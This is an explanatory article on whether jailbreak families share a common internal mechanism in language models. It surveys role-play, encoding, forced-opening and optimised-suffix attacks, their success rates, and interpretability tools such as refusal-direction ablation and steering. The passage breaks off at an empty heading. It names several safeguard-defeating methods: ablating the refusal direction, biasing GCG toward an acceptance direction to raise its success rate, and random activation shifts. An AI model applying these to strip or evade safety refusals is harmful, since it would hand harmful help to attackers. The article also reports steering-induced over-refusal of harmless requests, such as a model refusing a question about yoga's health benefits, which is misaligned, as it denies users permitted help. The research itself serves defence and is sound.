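# Whether different jailbreak families share a common internal mechanism in language models

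## What is a jailbreak family, and how is a model's internal state compared across families?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, such as those for weapons advice or help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak using two prompts. The model has learned to refuse a plain request P, so the attacker submits a modified request P′ in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to P. Most research on how jailbreaks work inside a model compares the model's state on P with its state on P′.

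Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after the release of ChatGPT. The techniques now in circulation range from stories to strings of gibberish, but they may still work the same way inside the model. If they all disturb the same internal step, a developer who protects that step can defend against many attacks at once, including some that nobody has invented yet. Otherwise, each technique may need its own defence.

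### The main families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that share a surface technique. Role-play prompts ask the model to answer as a character, or within a fiction, where a refusal would be out of place. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) also includes harmless-looking contexts, such as a supposed academic study, in this family. Other prompts constrain the form of the answer, either by requiring it to begin with words of agreement (a forced opening) or by forbidding common refusal phrases (an instruction not to refuse). Encodings and ciphers rewrite the request in a notation that a capable model can decode, such as Base64, a standard way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

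Optimised suffixes are strings, usually unintelligible to people, that a search algorithm constructs and the attacker appends to the request. The best-known algorithm is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Persuasive rewriting keeps the request in ordinary language but adds argument, appeals to authority or false urgency. A second language model can do the rewriting. In PAIR, a 2023 method by Chao and colleagues, an attacking model revises its prompt based on the target model's replies. Many-shot prompts place many examples of unsafe answers before the real request.

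Researchers who group jailbreaks by attack technique often say they group them by "mechanism", but they don't mean a mechanism inside the model. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) proposes a "mechanism-first" taxonomy for MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The taxonomy sorts attacks by how the attacker manipulates a single prompt, and it assumes no access to the model's weights. It therefore can't show whether two categories disturb the same computation in the model, or whether prompts within one category disturb different ones.

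The boundaries between families also differ between taxonomies. Wei and colleagues treat "distractor" prompts, which place the harmful request among many unrelated ones, as similar to encodings because both take the model outside the range of its safety training. Giarrusso and colleagues classify the same prompts as cognitive overload and keep encodings in a separate family. Real attacks also mix techniques. The MLCommons taxonomy assigns each prompt to one category by its dominant technique, which is sensible for counting but hides the other techniques.

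### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later work still starts from them. One is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a forced opening tells the model to begin its response with certain agreeable words. The instruction is harmless in itself, so the model follows it. A refusal would be very unlikely to follow those words in the kind of text the model first trained on, so the model goes on to answer the request.

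The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training does not address. For example, a large model learns Base64 from web text and can follow instructions written in it, but its safety training probably contained few or no examples of refusing such instructions.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including unmodified requests as a control, on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer from two leading models of the time, both long superseded.

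| Technique | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play (most successful prompt) | 75% | 0% |
| Forced opening | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction not to refuse | 25% | 16% |
| Base64, for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Distractor requests | 44% | 47% |
| Several techniques combined | 94% | 81% |

Small changes to the prompts support the proposed explanations by showing that the wording of the extra instruction mattered, not just its presence. When the forced opening was a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When the rules invited apologies and caveats instead of forbidding them, the success rate fell from 25% to zero.

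In the Claude column, every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, but encodings and distractors still worked. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The result is only weak evidence that the attacks have separate causes, because the model also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play format. The training may have taught it to reject the format itself, in which case the result would tell us little about how role-play attacks had worked before.

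Attack techniques also vary in how well they work on newer models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied eleven attacks to eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average. Encoding attacks, direct commands to override the rules and small perturbations of the wording all stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%, compared with 11.1% without any attack. These figures are rough because the automated judge marked 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe in a check against human labels. The rate for encoding attacks may also be low because some models failed to decode the request, rather than because their safety training held.

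An attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the harmful answer, thus does not show what happens inside the model when a particular prompt arrives. Neither do the two explanations, which describe how training went wrong and suggest more than one cause. A model with competing objectives might register the harm and answer anyway, while a model facing an unfamiliar encoding might never register it. These readings are natural but not the only possible ones, and researchers can test them because harm recognition and refusal can be measured separately. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude and described their own confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood. *Generalization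 Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

To compare a model's internal state across jailbreak families, researchers need access to the numbers inside the model, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small or old.

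A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

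$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The plus signs mean that both components add to the vector instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

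Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors near the end of a prompt can carry information about all of it. In a chat model, a template adds fixed markers after the user's text to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The final token of the user's text is called the last instruction token, and the template tokens between it and the answer are called the post-instruction tokens. Researchers measure at one of these two places, and the choice matters a good deal.

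### Four tools for comparing activations

A direction is a vector in the space of activations that is meant to stand for some property. The usual way to find one is a difference of means. Take a set $A$ of prompts that have the property and a set $B$ of prompts that lack it, record the activation at the same layer and token position for each, and subtract the averages:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

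Averaging tends to cancel random variation among the prompts and leave the systematic differences between the sets, including unintended ones. For example, if the prompts in $A$ are also longer than those in $B$, the direction will partly reflect length.

The same subtraction can describe a jailbreak family. For example, if $A$ is a set of harmful requests in role-play form and $B$ is the same requests in plain form, the result is the average change that role-play makes to the model's state. This is called the jailbreak vector for that family. Researchers can compute one vector for each family and measure how similar the vectors are.

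Cosine similarity is the standard measure of likeness. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Length plays no part in it. Researchers use it to compare two directions, and also to ask how strongly a single prompt's activation lines up with a known direction.

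Steering and ablation change the activations while the model runs, so that one can see what the change does to the answer. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, $x' = x + \alpha r$, or subtracts it if $\alpha$ is negative. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the direction scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x).$$

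If a two-dimensional activation is (3, 4) and the direction points along the first axis, ablating that direction changes the activation to (0, 4). Researchers can also ablate a component of the model, such as a single part of the attention mechanism, by removing its output.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a probability, such as the probability that the request is harmful or that the jailbreak will succeed. Its accuracy on unseen prompts indicates whether that information can be read from the activations. The hardest test of whether families share a mechanism is the probe's accuracy on a jailbreak family left out of its training. Measuring similarity, predicting a label and changing the model's answer support different claims about a shared mechanism.

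### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues used most of these tools in 2024 to study how models refuse harmful requests. They tested 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every post-instruction token. They then tried these candidate vectors on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

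The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers ablated the chosen direction at all layers and tokens, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers, as measured by a search for stock refusal phrases and a separate safety classifier. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

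To compare ablation with ordinary jailbreaks, the researchers made an equivalent change to the models' weights and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The attack success rate for Qwen 7B was 79.2%, compared with 7.0% for plain requests. For Llama-2 7B, it was 79.9% without the default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with it. Removing one direction therefore did not always remove refusal, even in these models, and the researchers could not attribute the difference to the content of the system prompt alone. The modified models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability, so it is unlikely that the edit had merely damaged them. However, they scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

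One further experiment links the refusal direction to jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found an optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the set, and ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the last token. It was high for the instructions alone and with random suffixes, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised suffix. They also examined the eight attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the optimised suffix present they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal shrank.

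This account of how a jailbreak might work is clear, but it rests on one suffix in one very small model, as the authors acknowledge. They also leave open what the direction represents. It separates harmful from harmless instructions, so it could represent harm or danger rather than the decision to refuse. Researchers have since used the term "refusal direction" for slightly different measurements. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same formulas on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it contrasts refused with non-refused prompts and reads the two models at different token positions. Two studies of "the refusal direction" may therefore have measured different vectors. Later work also found more than one refusal direction within a model. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), describe whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There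 Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering with them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

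## What would count as a shared mechanism?

Similar activations across jailbreak families, or a single steering vector that works on several of them, can support three different claims. The weakest is that all successful jailbreaks end in compliance, which is true by definition.

A stronger claim is that jailbreaks have a final common pathway, meaning that different families disturb different steps but all their effects pass through one later step that determines the answer. For example, encodings might block harm recognition, while role-play might block only the refusal that should follow it. The claim would be false if a model had several routes to refusal that never meet, and the multiple refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are consistent with that possibility.

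The strongest claim is that different jailbreak families share a cause, meaning that they first disturb the same internal step. This would be true if role-play, encodings and optimised suffixes all worked by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. A shared cause would normally lead to a final common pathway, since the same disturbance would travel through the same later steps. A final common pathway does not imply a shared cause, because different initial disturbances could lead to it.

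Researchers do not always separate these claims. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that jailbreak vectors from different families are similar and that one family's vector can stop attacks from another, and inferred a shared mechanism. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) calls this idea the universality hypothesis and rejects it because probes trained on some attack methods predicted success inconsistently on others. The two conclusions conflict only if both papers use "mechanism" in the same sense.

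### What each claim predicts

The table shows what four kinds of evidence should look like if each claim is true. "Early" means before the step that determines the answer, and "late" means at that step or after it.

| Evidence | Only compliance in common | Final common pathway | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of jailbreak vectors | Some overlap just before the answer | Low early, high late | High early and late |
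| Steering with another family's vector | No better than an unrelated vector of equal size | Restores refusal without repairing the early step | Repairs the early step, and refusal follows |
| Probe tested on a held-out family | Works only just before the answer | Fails early, works late | Works early and late |
| Giving one component the output it has on the plain request | Each family needs a different component | One late component restores refusal in every family | One early component restores refusal in every family |

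Different jailbreak families could share a cause, or they could have separate causes that converge on a final common pathway. Measurements taken late in the model's computation would look much the same in either case. Distinguishing the two requires measuring earlier or checking exactly what an intervention repaired.

### A two-number example

Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, one for harm recognition and one for refusal, and the model refuses whenever the refusal number exceeds 2.

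| Prompt | Harm recognition | Refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 4 | Refuses |
| Same request as role-play | 3 | 0 | Answers |
| Same request, encoded | 0 | 0 | Answers |

The two attacks work differently by construction. The role-play leaves harm recognition untouched and removes the refusal, while the encoding removes both. The role-play shifts the state by (0, −4) and the encoding shifts it by (−3, −4). Their cosine similarity is

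$$\frac{(0)(-3) + (-4)(-4)}{4 \times 5} = \frac{16}{20} = 0.8,$$

which most researchers would call high.

Steering also transfers between the two jailbreaks. Subtracting the role-play shift from the encoded state gives (0, 0) − (0, −4) = (0, 4). The model now refuses the encoded request, but harm recognition, the step that the encoding disturbed first, is still 0. Subtracting the encoding shift from the role-play state gives (6, 4), so the model also refuses the role-play request, with harm recognition at twice its normal value. Two jailbreaks with separate causes can therefore show high similarity and successful transfer in both directions.

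The difference matters for defence because a detector that uses only the harm number would catch the role-play, where that number is 3, but miss the encoded request, where it is 0. A probe for jailbreak success could use the refusal number, and it would then transfer perfectly between the two families even though they don't share a cause.

Replacing components is a better way to test whether two jailbreaks share a mechanism. Suppose a later component computes the refusal number from the harm number, and role-play interferes with this component but encoding does not. Copying the harm number from the plain request into the encoded run before the later component acts then raises refusal to 4. The same copy doesn't change refusal in the role-play run, because the harm number there is already 3.

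### The selection problem

Two common choices in experimental design guarantee some overlap between jailbreak families, even if the families work in different ways. Researchers study only successful attacks, and they measure activations shortly before the model responds. At that point, the model is about to refuse each plain request but answer its jailbreak version, so the difference in activations always includes the change from refusing to answering.

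To see how much this can matter, write the vector for family $j$ as $v_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the change from coming refusal to coming compliance and $u_j$ is whatever is peculiar to the family. Assume that two families have nothing else in common, so that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles to each other and to $c$, and that both have length $\lVert u \rVert$. Then

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{\lVert c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

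If the shared compliance part and the parts specific to each jailbreak family are equally long, the similarity is 0.5. It approaches 1 as the compliance part grows, which may well happen towards the end of the computation.

There is good evidence that activations at late token positions track the answer the model is about to give. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token in three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly lay with refused harmful requests. At the last post-instruction token, they lay closer to accepted harmless requests, so the later position sorted requests mainly by what the model was about to do. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reached a similar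 conclusion on other tasks, finding that the activations that make effective steering vectors are best explained by what the model is about to do.

Reading at the last instruction token reduces the problem but may not remove it, because a model can often already produce a refusal from that point. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the post-instruction tokens, so that the three models had to answer straight after the user's text, they still refused between 59% and 85% of harmful requests.

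Ball and colleagues also took their vectors from the last instruction token. They built vectors only for families that worked on a given model, because they considered a steering vector meaningful only for a working jailbreak. That is reasonable when the aim is to undo an attack, but it selects on the outcome. The selection could have been stricter, since each vector averages over 282 pairs of prompts and many of the chosen families failed on a good share of requests.

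Adding failed attacks does not solve the problem by itself. A probe that separates successes from failures at the final token may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give, and such a probe would transfer to a new family under any of the three claims. Good transfer at this position is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Poor transfer is more surprising and needs an explanation, but the explanation may be that the probe learned wording or formatting that the new family lacks.

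### What a successful steering experiment shows

When steering changes a model's answer, it shows that later layers respond to the edit. It doesn't show whether the edit restored what the jailbreak removed, although steering is often treated as the decisive test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a test for this kind of question.

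Researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then flipped the model's internal value for one part of the state while leaving the written token unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the flipped value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank (the number of dimensions an edit can alter). When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed to match. Later computation therefore used the edited value as a state, so the edit did more than push the model towards one answer.

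The same researchers got a different result with ordinary steering vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. They added these vectors to prompts whose examples were scrambled. The vectors achieved 54% of the effect of restoring the model's natural activations at all later layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference in activations between scrambled and correct prompts. When the researchers shrank them to that length, the effect fell below 2% in both models. Restoring the natural activation at only the layer where the vectors were added also did almost nothing.

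This evidence covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked there, and the tasks had nothing to do with refusal. It still matters for interpreting jailbreak experiments. Ball and colleagues measured each of their vectors at a single token, but they rescaled them all to the same length and subtracted them at every token. That is a fair way to compare vectors, but it does not exactly reverse what the jailbreak did.

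A closer equivalent of the state-tracking test would ask the model a question that should get different answers depending on whether it reflects harm recognition or refusal. Zhao and colleagues did this by appending a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. With harmless prompts, steering along the harmfulness direction made models answer yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. In the two-number example, a model in the corrected encoded state (0, 4) would refuse the request but show no sign of recognizing the harm.

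Steering can also undo an attack through a different mechanism from the one the attack used. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied refusal vectors made by different methods and found that they rely on functionally interchangeable circuits when added at the same layer. The vectors act mainly through the information that attention heads pass along, and hardly at all through which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing all attention scores reduced the vectors' performance by only 8.83% across three model families. By contrast, the optimised suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined drew attention away from the harmful request. If a refusal vector stopped such a suffix, it could do so without returning attention to the request. The interchangeable circuits make a final common pathway for refusal more plausible, but they provide little evidence about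 what jailbreaks disturb first.

A related difficulty is that behaviour does not single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that adding $\alpha v$ at a layer changes the model's outputs by $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

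$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever the outputs ignore at least one direction.

They tested this on two small models with five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Two standard ways of extracting a vector for the same trait gave cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the effects on the trait differed little. Two vectors would also count as equivalent if neither had much effect, which weakens this evidence. The mathematical point still holds within the approximation. Two families' vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity and act on the same late step, so low similarity does not refute a final common pathway.

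### What a probe shows

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model does not use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites earlier work by Park and colleagues on how a direction can encode a variable without governing the model's choices. So when a probe accurately detects harm during a successful jailbreak, the model may still recognize the harm without this triggering a refusal, or the probe may be reading information that never influenced the model's behavior. Distinguishing between these explanations requires intervening on the direction that the probe found.

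Measurements of how well activations separate have the same limit. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple separation statistics predict how well steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link for separability and for how closely individual activation differences agree in direction. Both papers describe their evidence as correlational and allow that something else may cause both the separation and the steering success. Similarly, jailbreak vectors could be highly similar and transfer well between families because the model is about to comply in each case, and then the similarity and the transfer would not be independent evidence.

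### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparing successful and failed attempts that use the same technique separates the effect of success from the effect of format. The jailbreak vector for role-play partly reflects the added character and scene, whether or not the attack works. Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests and trained probes to predict success, with equal numbers of successes and failures overall. The numbers also need to be equal within each method, because otherwise a probe can predict success accurately just by identifying the methods that usually succeed.

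Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, sorted requests by whether a role-play wrapper (the text placed around a request) reversed the refusal or left it in place, and compared the two groups. They could make this comparison in only three of their four models. An attack that nearly always works leaves too few failures to study. Small groups also make comparisons unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied so much that real differences between prompt types disappeared.

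Steering with a random vector of equal size shows how much of a steering effect comes merely from disrupting the model. In the four models that Ball and colleagues describe as susceptible to jailbreaks, subtracting a random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks that had succeeded, sometimes because the answer no longer addressed the question.

A comparison also needs unrelated directions that carry real structure, because a random vector is an easy control to beat. Shih and colleagues rescaled other vectors to the length of their Qwen steering vector. Three structured ones, including a vector for a different task, produced 61% to 67% of the reference effect, compared with 54% for the intended vector and 18% for a random one. With a random control alone, the intended vector would have looked specific to its task. In Llama it was specific, so researchers have to check this for each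 model.

Comparing against unrelated directions also helps researchers guard against a geometric artefact in similarity scores. If they compute every family's vector from the same plain requests, all the vectors start from the same point, which can make unrelated families look similar. For example, if the average activations for plain requests, role-play and encodings are three unrelated, equidistant points, they form an equilateral triangle. The two vectors that start at the plain requests then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 even though the families have nothing in common.

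Ball and colleagues included an unrelated vector for happiness and a vector for translation into Italian, which starts from the same plain requests as the jailbreak vectors but did not work as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to one another. The Italian result suggests that the common starting point does not explain all the similarity. It does not resolve the selection problem, because a failed attack also lacks the change associated with upcoming compliance. Ball and colleagues also removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors to test how much of the similarity and transfer depended on it.

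Comparing harmful requests with matched harmless ones in the same wrapping helps identify what each jailbreak disrupts. Suppose a harmless request has the state (0, 0) in the two-number model, and neither role-play nor encoding changes it. The difference between harmful and harmless requests is then (3, 0) under role-play and (0, 0) under encoding. This shows that the model still recognizes harm under role-play but not under encoding, which was hard to see from the jailbreak vectors alone.

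Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. Such counterparts can be used to test whether a steering edit that restores refusal affects only harmful requests. One of the edits that restored refusal also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. In some of the study's comparisons, the plain requests to Llama and Qwen came with a system prompt that the wrapped requests lacked, so those comparisons measure the effect of the system prompt as well as the wrapping.

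A probe or vector needs to be tested on attack families left out of its training, because it can succeed on familiar attacks by relying on their surface form. Leaving out one method is an easier test if training still includes others from the same family. Two role-play prompts, for example, use largely the same surface technique. Kirch and colleagues left out one method at a time, which does not guarantee that a whole family was missing from training.

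No single token position allows a fair comparison of all jailbreak families. The last instruction token is part of the request in a plain prompt, but part of the suffix when an optimised suffix is added. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this mismatch in one of their measurements by averaging over the request's own tokens. However, a suffix placed after the request cannot change the activations of those tokens, because tokens cannot attend to later ones, so harm recognition measured there would look intact however the suffix worked. A comparison across families therefore needs measurements at several positions, such as the request, the last instruction token and the first tokens of the answer, and at several layers for each position.

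Experiments that replace components need random controls too, since changing enough of a model will change its answers. Chowdhury and colleagues compared their chosen attention heads with random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Even with these controls, averaging over a family can hide differences inside it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strategy may work for one category of harm and not for another. Its method searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse one particular jailbreak.

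## Do successful jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model?

The simplest possible shared cause is that every successful jailbreak makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Researchers test this by recording the model's activations on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then checking which group the activations on jailbreak prompts resemble. Some studies have found that successful jailbreaks move towards the harmless group, while others have found them apart from both groups or among the harmful prompts.

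### Movement towards the harmless prompts

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts as reference points, or anchors. The two sets have similar wording and length, which is meant to leave harm as the main difference between them. For example, a harmless question about how to capture precious moments with a camera is paired with a harmful one about how to capture a person.

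The researchers recorded each anchor's activation at the last input token and the final layer. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The top two directions define a plane on which any prompt can be plotted. If $c_r$ is the average position of the harmful anchors on this plane and $c_a$ is the average position of the harmless ones, the acceptance direction is

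$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}.$$

In Llama-2 7B, the plane captured 50.4% of the variance in the anchors' activations, and most of that was variation between the two groups.

The researchers then attacked 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. The table shows how far the average prompt still was from the harmless centre along the acceptance direction. For comparison, the harmful and harmless centres are about 90 units apart in Llama-2, 75 in Llama-3 and 79 in Gemma.

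| Prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 85.0 | 54.4 | 71.5 |
| GCG, failed / successful | 72.6 / 45.5 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 40.7 / 38.3 |
| AutoDAN, failed / successful | 74.9 / 46.1 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 61.0 / 43.5 |
| PAIR, failed / successful | 37.5 / 28.9 | 29.3 / 27.2 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

In Llama-2 7B, successful GCG prompts lay about half of the way from the harmful centre to the harmless one, compared with about a fifth for failed prompts. The difference was much smaller in Llama-3, and the AutoDAN figure for successes in that model comes from a single prompt. The exception was PAIR on Gemma, where failed prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than successful ones did.

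Lin and colleagues attribute this exception to Gemma's lack of explicit safety training. The model separated the anchors poorly, with the difference between the groups accounting for only 8% of the variance in the full activations. But Gemma answered fewer than 5% of the plain harmful requests in the same study, so it must distinguish harmful from harmless requests in some way that the plane does not capture.

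Comparisons across jailbreak families support the idea less. In Llama-2 7B, failed PAIR prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than successful GCG or AutoDAN prompts did. This may be because PAIR sometimes softens a request until little harm remains, and the study also counted unrelated answers as failures. Whatever the reason, distance along this direction does not by itself determine whether a jailbreak works.

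The gap between successes and failures also depended on when the search ended. GCG and AutoDAN normally stopped as soon as an attack worked. When the researchers let GCG run to the end, the gap shrank from 27.1 to 13.3 units in Llama-2 7B and reversed slightly in Gemma.

To test whether this movement helps cause jailbreaks to succeed, the researchers changed GCG's search to favour prompts that moved along the acceptance direction. GCG's success rate rose from 41% to 69% in Llama-2 7B and from 26% to 62% in Llama-2 13B. The same change made little difference to AutoDAN in most models and lowered its success rate in Gemma from 60% to 46%.

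Moving along the acceptance direction can therefore help a suffix work, but it is not enough. In Llama-2 7B, failed prompts from the modified search averaged 32.6 units from the harmless centre, closer than successful prompts from ordinary GCG. Closeness at this late point may also reflect that the model is about to accept the request, rather than that it represents the request as harmless.

### A boundary around the harmful prompts

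*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that a model detects harm only while the activation is inside a closed region, and that a jailbreak works by pushing the activation out of that region. Under this explanation, the activation does not have to end up among those of harmless prompts.

The researchers studied Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama without additional safety training. They used 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreak prompts from seven methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. They recorded the last token's activation at each of the model's 32 layers and mapped the activations in two dimensions with multidimensional scaling, which approximately preserves the distances between points.

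On these maps, the harmful prompts formed a cluster that overlapped with the harmless prompts, while most jailbreaks lay outside it. The pattern changed with depth:

- In the early layers, the jailbreaks were widely scattered beyond the harmful cluster.
- In the middle layers, they lay closer to the harmless prompts but still outside the cluster.
- In the deep layers, they bunched together and partly overlapped the cluster.

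Gao and colleagues also measured the overlap without a map. They drew a sphere around the centre of the harmful activations, large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations they examined fell inside it.

To test whether leaving the region is enough to stop refusals, they took harmful requests and added a randomly oriented vector of length $r$ to the activation at one layer. Without a shift, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. The refusal rate fell as $r$ grew, and most of the fall came within a narrow range, such as 10 to 20 units at the first layer. The researchers called the point of steepest decline the most vulnerable distance:

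$$\mathrm{MVD} = \arg\min_r \frac{d(\mathrm{DSR})}{dr}.$$

The defence success rate (DSR) here is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. The most vulnerable distance grew with depth, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the boundary widening in later layers. A simpler possible explanation is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth and a shift of fixed size changes them proportionally less.

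The random shifts are still evidence against the idea that refusal fails only when a request looks harmless. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one. A random shift of length $r$ typically moves the activation by about $r/\sqrt{4096} = r/64$ along the line between harmful and harmless prompts, and is as likely to move it away from the harmless prompts as towards them. Refusals can therefore fail with very little movement towards the harmless prompts at the layer where the shift is made.

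That does not show that jailbreaks work the same way. A large random shift may simply damage the model, and an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful. In one example, the model complied after a shift of 30 units, declined after 80 and complied again after 100, this time in the form of a slide presentation. A single closed boundary would not easily explain this pattern. Random vectors can also have the opposite effect. In steering experiments by Ball and colleagues, random vectors stopped some jailbreaks that had worked.

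Many of the jailbreak prompts also probably failed. When Gao and colleagues tested a defence based on the boundary, the undefended model refused 82% of prompts from AdvPrompter, which supplied nearly half of the study's jailbreaks, and 87.5% of prompts that used a single suffix for every request. If the model refused the mapped prompts at similar rates, it refused many requests whose activations had left the harmful region. Leaving the region would then not be enough for a jailbreak to succeed.

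### Jailbreaks that stay distinct or look harmful

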